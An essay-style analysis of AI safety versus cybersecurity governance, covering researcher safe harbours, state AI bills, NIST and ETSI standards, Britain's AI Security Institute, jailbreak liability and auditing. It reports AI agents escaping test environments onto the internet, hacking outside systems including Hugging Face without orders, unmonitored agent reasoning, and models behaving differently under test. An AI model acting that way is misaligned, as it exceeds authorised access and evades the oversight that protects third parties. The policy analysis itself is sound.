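The flaw was real, whatever rules Cathedral broke. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, but they could not have found the flaw that way because it had nothing to do with the model. A cybersecurity red team would have looked at suppliers early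 on.

The repair followed the usual pattern of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix, then turned it back on. But nobody has publicly named the supplier, so its other customers can't easily check whether intruders used the same route against them.

### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who breaks a programme's rules, or is accused of it, may lose the legal protection the programme offers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but a company can still sue a researcher or close the account that the research depends on. People who test jailbreaks are particularly exposed because they often have to break a model's terms of use to do their work. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked AI companies in 2024 to offer a safe harbour,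 a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules.

State laws on advanced AI haven't filled the gap. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026), which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found no safe harbour or new offence for researchers in any of the ten. The bills regulate large developers, which must publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents.

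A Michigan bill could indirectly make it harder for authorised testers to use AI models. It would make developers plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no mention of who authorised the access. That duty would give a developer another reason to refuse an ambiguous request, even from a tester with a signed contract. The bill covers only incidents that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes close to that. But a developer can't wait to see how much damage a request will do, so it has to build filters around what the model could do, and those filters affect ordinary testers too.

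Disclose.io rightly labels this chain of reasoning an inference. AI companies refused hacking requests long before these bills existed, so it would be hard to show that a law caused any particular refusal. Better evidence would be a rise in refusals of authorised work soon after a law took effect, with no new model or jailbreak to explain it.

The four enacted laws are better worded than the Michigan bill. They concern attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so they exclude a tester who directs the work. An automated scanner on an authorised job could still meet that part of the definition, because nobody supervises each step. Only Connecticut deals with this. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner granted, so an authorised test is not an attack, however little a human supervises it. A developer in Connecticut is still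 free to treat the test as misuse and block the tester's account.

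## Whose standards and institutions should apply

Suppose an AI company wants to show outsiders that it can safely test an agent that can hack. A safety engineer would ask how likely the test is to hurt someone and whether that risk is tolerable. A cybersecurity auditor would ask which controls the company has and look for evidence that they work. The company would probably offer capability test results, which might satisfy neither of them.

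### What counts as proof

Safety engineering starts from a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, formalised this approach during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, stress that Starr also thought technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

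The agreed threshold determines how reliable a safety device has to be. Suppose a chemical plant would have a fatal explosion once every ten years without an emergency shutdown system, and the regulator tolerates one every 50,000 years. The system must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. Engineers class this requirement as safety integrity level 3 out of 4, which covers risk reductions by factors of 1,000 to 10,000.

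The new filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and based on that rate alone it would just reach level 2. But the levels assume that emergencies happen independently of the device's weaknesses, whereas an attacker can search for the cases the filter misses.

Engineers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Fearnley and Habli trace the idea back more than sixty years to the British nuclear industry. The setting is essential, just as aviation regulators certify a specific type of aircraft against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that nobody can assess an AI model's safety in the abstract either.

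Cybersecurity practitioners seldom have a credible figure for the chance of a break-in, because it depends on who attacks. They rely more on catalogues of controls, such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53. An auditor checks whether an organisation has the controls it needs and whether its staff use them, for example whether anyone reads the logs. Even a successful audit can't establish that a determined intruder would fail.

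AI companies mostly rely on the capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the model needs stronger safeguards. This method can give a warning before anyone gets hurt, and before anyone knows how customers will use the model. Its weakness is that the company usually chooses the threshold, the test and the safeguards.

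| Tradition | What it tries to show | Typical evidence | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | The remaining risk is tolerable in this use | Failure rates, hazard analysis, a safety case | Regulators and legislators |
| Cybersecurity | The necessary controls exist and work | Audits and independent tests | Mostly the system's owner |
| AI companies | The safeguards match what the model can do | Capability tests and red teaming | Mostly the developer |

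OpenAI's July test was a capability test, and it succeeded in showing that the agents could hack. An audit of controls would probably have found that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. A safety case would have had to list an escape onto the internet as a hazard and argue that the test environment prevented it. A reviewer could then have asked about the agents that had already reached the internet in May.

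Copying one older industry is unlikely to be enough. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that many risk disciplines deal only with accidents or natural events such as bad weather, and recommends learning about adversaries from cybersecurity.

### How NIST and ETSI divide the subject

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. A safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a resilient one withstands unexpected events or recovers from them. NIST refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety, and to its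 own Cybersecurity Framework and general Risk Management Framework for guidance on security.

NIST discusses misuse of a model under resilience, although the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts misuse as a safety problem. NIST puts the ability to shut down a misbehaving system under "safe". A developer whose agent hacked another company would therefore find advice on stopping the agent in one part of NIST's chapter and advice on unauthorised access in another.

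NIST's newer work mostly adds guidance on security. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) organises its advice under the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST is also preparing overlays for its 800-53 catalogue to help organisations identify the controls that matter most for AI.

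Progress has been slow. NIST stopped taking comments on the draft in January 2026 and held three more working sessions in April and May. In November the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as reviewing comments, so the advice was only a preliminary draft throughout the summer's break-ins. NIST is also revising the 2023 framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, and in April it published a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

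The European standards body ETSI has got further. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a European Standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standard. ETSI's document sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and a companion document explains how to check whether a system conforms.

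Claims about which field contains another are partly claims about who should be in charge. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, whereas Farlow expects cybersecurity to become a subset of AI security. Qi and colleagues mention a third view, from the security community, that AI safety is part of AI security.

Much of the standard would be familiar to anyone who runs a company network. For example, an AI system should get only the permissions it needs, and developers must keep separate, restricted environments for building and tuning models. One provision suits AI especially well because it is a sensible way to handle prompt injection. When developers can't remove a threat, they must tell the organisations that run the system, which must in turn warn users.

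The ETSI standard has gaps, though. It requires ("shall") organisations that run AI systems to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends ("should") that they analyse the logs. A company could meet the requirement by keeping records that nobody reads. The standard also only recommends using independent security testers.

ETSI also lets an organisation choose its controls according to cost and its "corporate risk tolerance". Starr would have objected if the risk fell on the public. Leaving the choice to the company is reasonable when the company bears most of the loss, as a shop does if its stock-keeping system fails, but harder to defend when the company's AI agent might break into somebody else's servers.

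### What a name leaves out

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, along with a new team to study criminal misuse of AI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

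The government gave conflicting accounts of whether this was a change. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025). But Kyle's department said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

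Hogarth may have been right about most of the work, but the institute had claimed a wider remit. Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier government document that included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy in the institute's list of safety-relevant properties. The new name made it easier to drop those subjects, because few people would expect a security institute to study unfair hiring software.

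Most of the remaining work is AI safety rather than AI security in the sense of protecting AI systems. Weapons and fraud are harms that a model can cause to others, so they count as safety under the direction test. The institute also still measures how often models cheat, which is an alignment question. Kyle's promise of continuity has therefore held fairly well, except on the subjects he removed.

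Others doubted the label would matter much. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that existing efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". He was more worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship.

Definitions have also determined which research a programme will fund. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. DARPA funded that work through a separate programme on deception. A researcher whose method helped a car recognise a stop sign both in fog and under a vandal's stickers would have had to leave the work on stickers out of the application to the NSF programme.

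Medical device regulation is good evidence that safety rules don't automatically cover attacks. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration still needed to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal cybersecurity requirement in 2022. AI regulators could easily repeat the mistake if they assume that rules for "AI safety" also cover security.

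Translation makes this harder. Like the Chinese *anquan*, the Russian word *bezopasnost* means both safety and security. During the nuclear era, American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because details of how they guarded weapons could expose weaknesses. They had to explain the difference to people whose languages used one word for both. An agreement to share methods for AI *anquan* would also need to specify whether it covered tests for dangerous behaviour, which a company can share at fairly low risk, or the arrangements for guarding a model's weights, which would be much riskier to share.

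An institution's name can change without changing its work. In September 2026 an executive order directed American agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI but left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). NIST's page now describes a "Cyber SI Profile", though it links to a draft that still has AI in its title, and the three areas of work are the same as before. The British government, by contrast, removed subjects along with the word.

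### When users defeat the guardrails

Even voluntary guidance can have legal consequences. The law firm Crowell (2026) thinks NIST's profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who accuse a company of negligence. Such a benchmark might help courts decide whether a developer is liable when a user bypasses its guardrails and harms someone.

Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law. One installs no guardrails, and if its model causes harm, a court could hold it liable, with some caveats. The other follows best practice, but a user bypasses its guardrails with an attack. A court might decide that the user's action broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that it didn't fall short of best practice for stopping such attacks, because the industry hasn't settled on one.

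This gives developers an odd advantage, because the difficulty of defending a model becomes a reason not to blame them for failing to defend it. The argument was stronger in 2024, when Qi and colleagues described it. A plaintiff can now point to ETSI's standard and ask why the developer ignored it, or argue that testers break nearly every guardrail eventually, so the developer should have expected its guardrails to fail and limited the damage.

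American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

*B* < *P* · *L*.

Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. The expected loss it prevents, *P* · *L*, is $5 million a year, which is more than the system costs, so the developer should have installed it. Engineers can often estimate *P* for accidents from past failures, but they usually can't do this for attacks, so the two sides in a lawsuit could produce very different figures that both sound plausible.

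Judging developers against a published standard seems more workable for courts than holding them liable for every jailbreak or excusing them whenever a user was at fault, provided that somebody keeps the standard up to date. Blanket liability would probably lead developers to refuse more of the ambiguous requests that defenders need to make, while excusing them would give them less reason to improve their guardrails. A standard could also cover cases like July's, in which OpenAI itself had reduced its models' refusals and no user had bypassed any safeguards.

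### "Safety revisionism" and concept creep

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or weakening the meaning of terms from safety engineering. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, treated a safety case as a source of targets for a model's robustness. In safety engineering, the target comes first, and the safety case argues that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to companies that promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating an acceptable probability.

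The misuse of terms could mislead a military official, who may read that a model has a safety case and assume that it meets established military standards. Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of extinction and of an arms race with China has helped companies set their own thresholds and push AI into defence before it is reliable. They point out that safety engineering makes power plants reliable, in response to a claim by JD Vance, the US vice president, that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants" and not by "hand-wringing about safety".

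Their complaint about vocabulary is convincing, and they are right to ask who authorized AI companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. But their account of motives fits companies that sell to the military better than it fits researchers such as Coxon, who resigned because he thought development was reckless. They also dismissed worries about a model's autonomy as speculative, which was easier to argue in April 2025, before agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to.

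Fearnley and Habli take a more neutral view of how the word has changed. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child, but now includes single incidents, unintentional acts and the behaviour of adults at work. In AI, "safety" has expanded from injury, property damage and pollution to include emotional wellbeing, social injustice and human extinction.

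A word as broad as "safety" can become useless. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched the word to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination. The word's vagueness also helps companies present general improvements in a model as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

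Supporters of a wider definition of safety reply that new hazards require one. The older definition developed around systems such as nuclear plants, which had clear boundaries and did harm in ways that engineers understood. A chatbot can hold personal conversations with millions of people and make some of them more anxious or dependent without causing an accident that an inspector could investigate. Fearnley and Habli warn that a definition confined to traditional safety science may miss such harm. They add that a wider definition could improve safety cases, because developers would have to state which harms they had considered.

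The charge that the meaning of "safety" has crept fits extinction less well than the other examples, because death was always a central concern of safety engineering. But Starr's method needs an estimate of the risk, and nobody can derive one for extinction from past accidents. Safety engineers can fairly ask AI researchers to admit this, but returning to the older definition wouldn't provide the data needed for an estimate.

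### Who gets a seat

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators on the dangers of AI. Lee objected that none of the three had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response, though he noted that Cotra had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wants to divide the work by expertise, with safety researchers defining how a system should behave, cybersecurity workers testing the controls around it, and investigators reconstructing what happened when it crossed a boundary.

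Cybersecurity specialists can also leave out other communities. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) credits the European standard to government cyber agencies, standards bodies and specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and names no organisation that works on alignment. This may have affected the standard's content. The standard recommends watching for unexpected changes in a model's behaviour and gives changing data and poisoned data as examples of causes, but it doesn't mention a model that looks for ways around its restrictions.

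The cybersecurity community has some reason to be modest about its record. In *Securing the Frontier*, Stifel recommends using the field's decades of experience and being honest about what has and hasn't worked. She thinks companies still lack good incentives to build security in from the start.

Auditors will be the next group to have a say in AI standards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. A firm that is good at checking passwords and logs may be poor at judging whether a model behaves differently during tests.

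The companies will also hire the people who inspect them. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply and can lose their licences, whereas the AI commitments are voluntary. If the January standards cover only controls, a company could pass its audit without showing much about its models' aims, and cybersecurity's standard of proof would apply more or less by default.

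Europe may apply more pressure. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

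The Commission may not have authority over the tests. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the law applies to a model on sale but not to a more dangerous one still in the laboratory. The July incident involved both kinds of model, but most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model.
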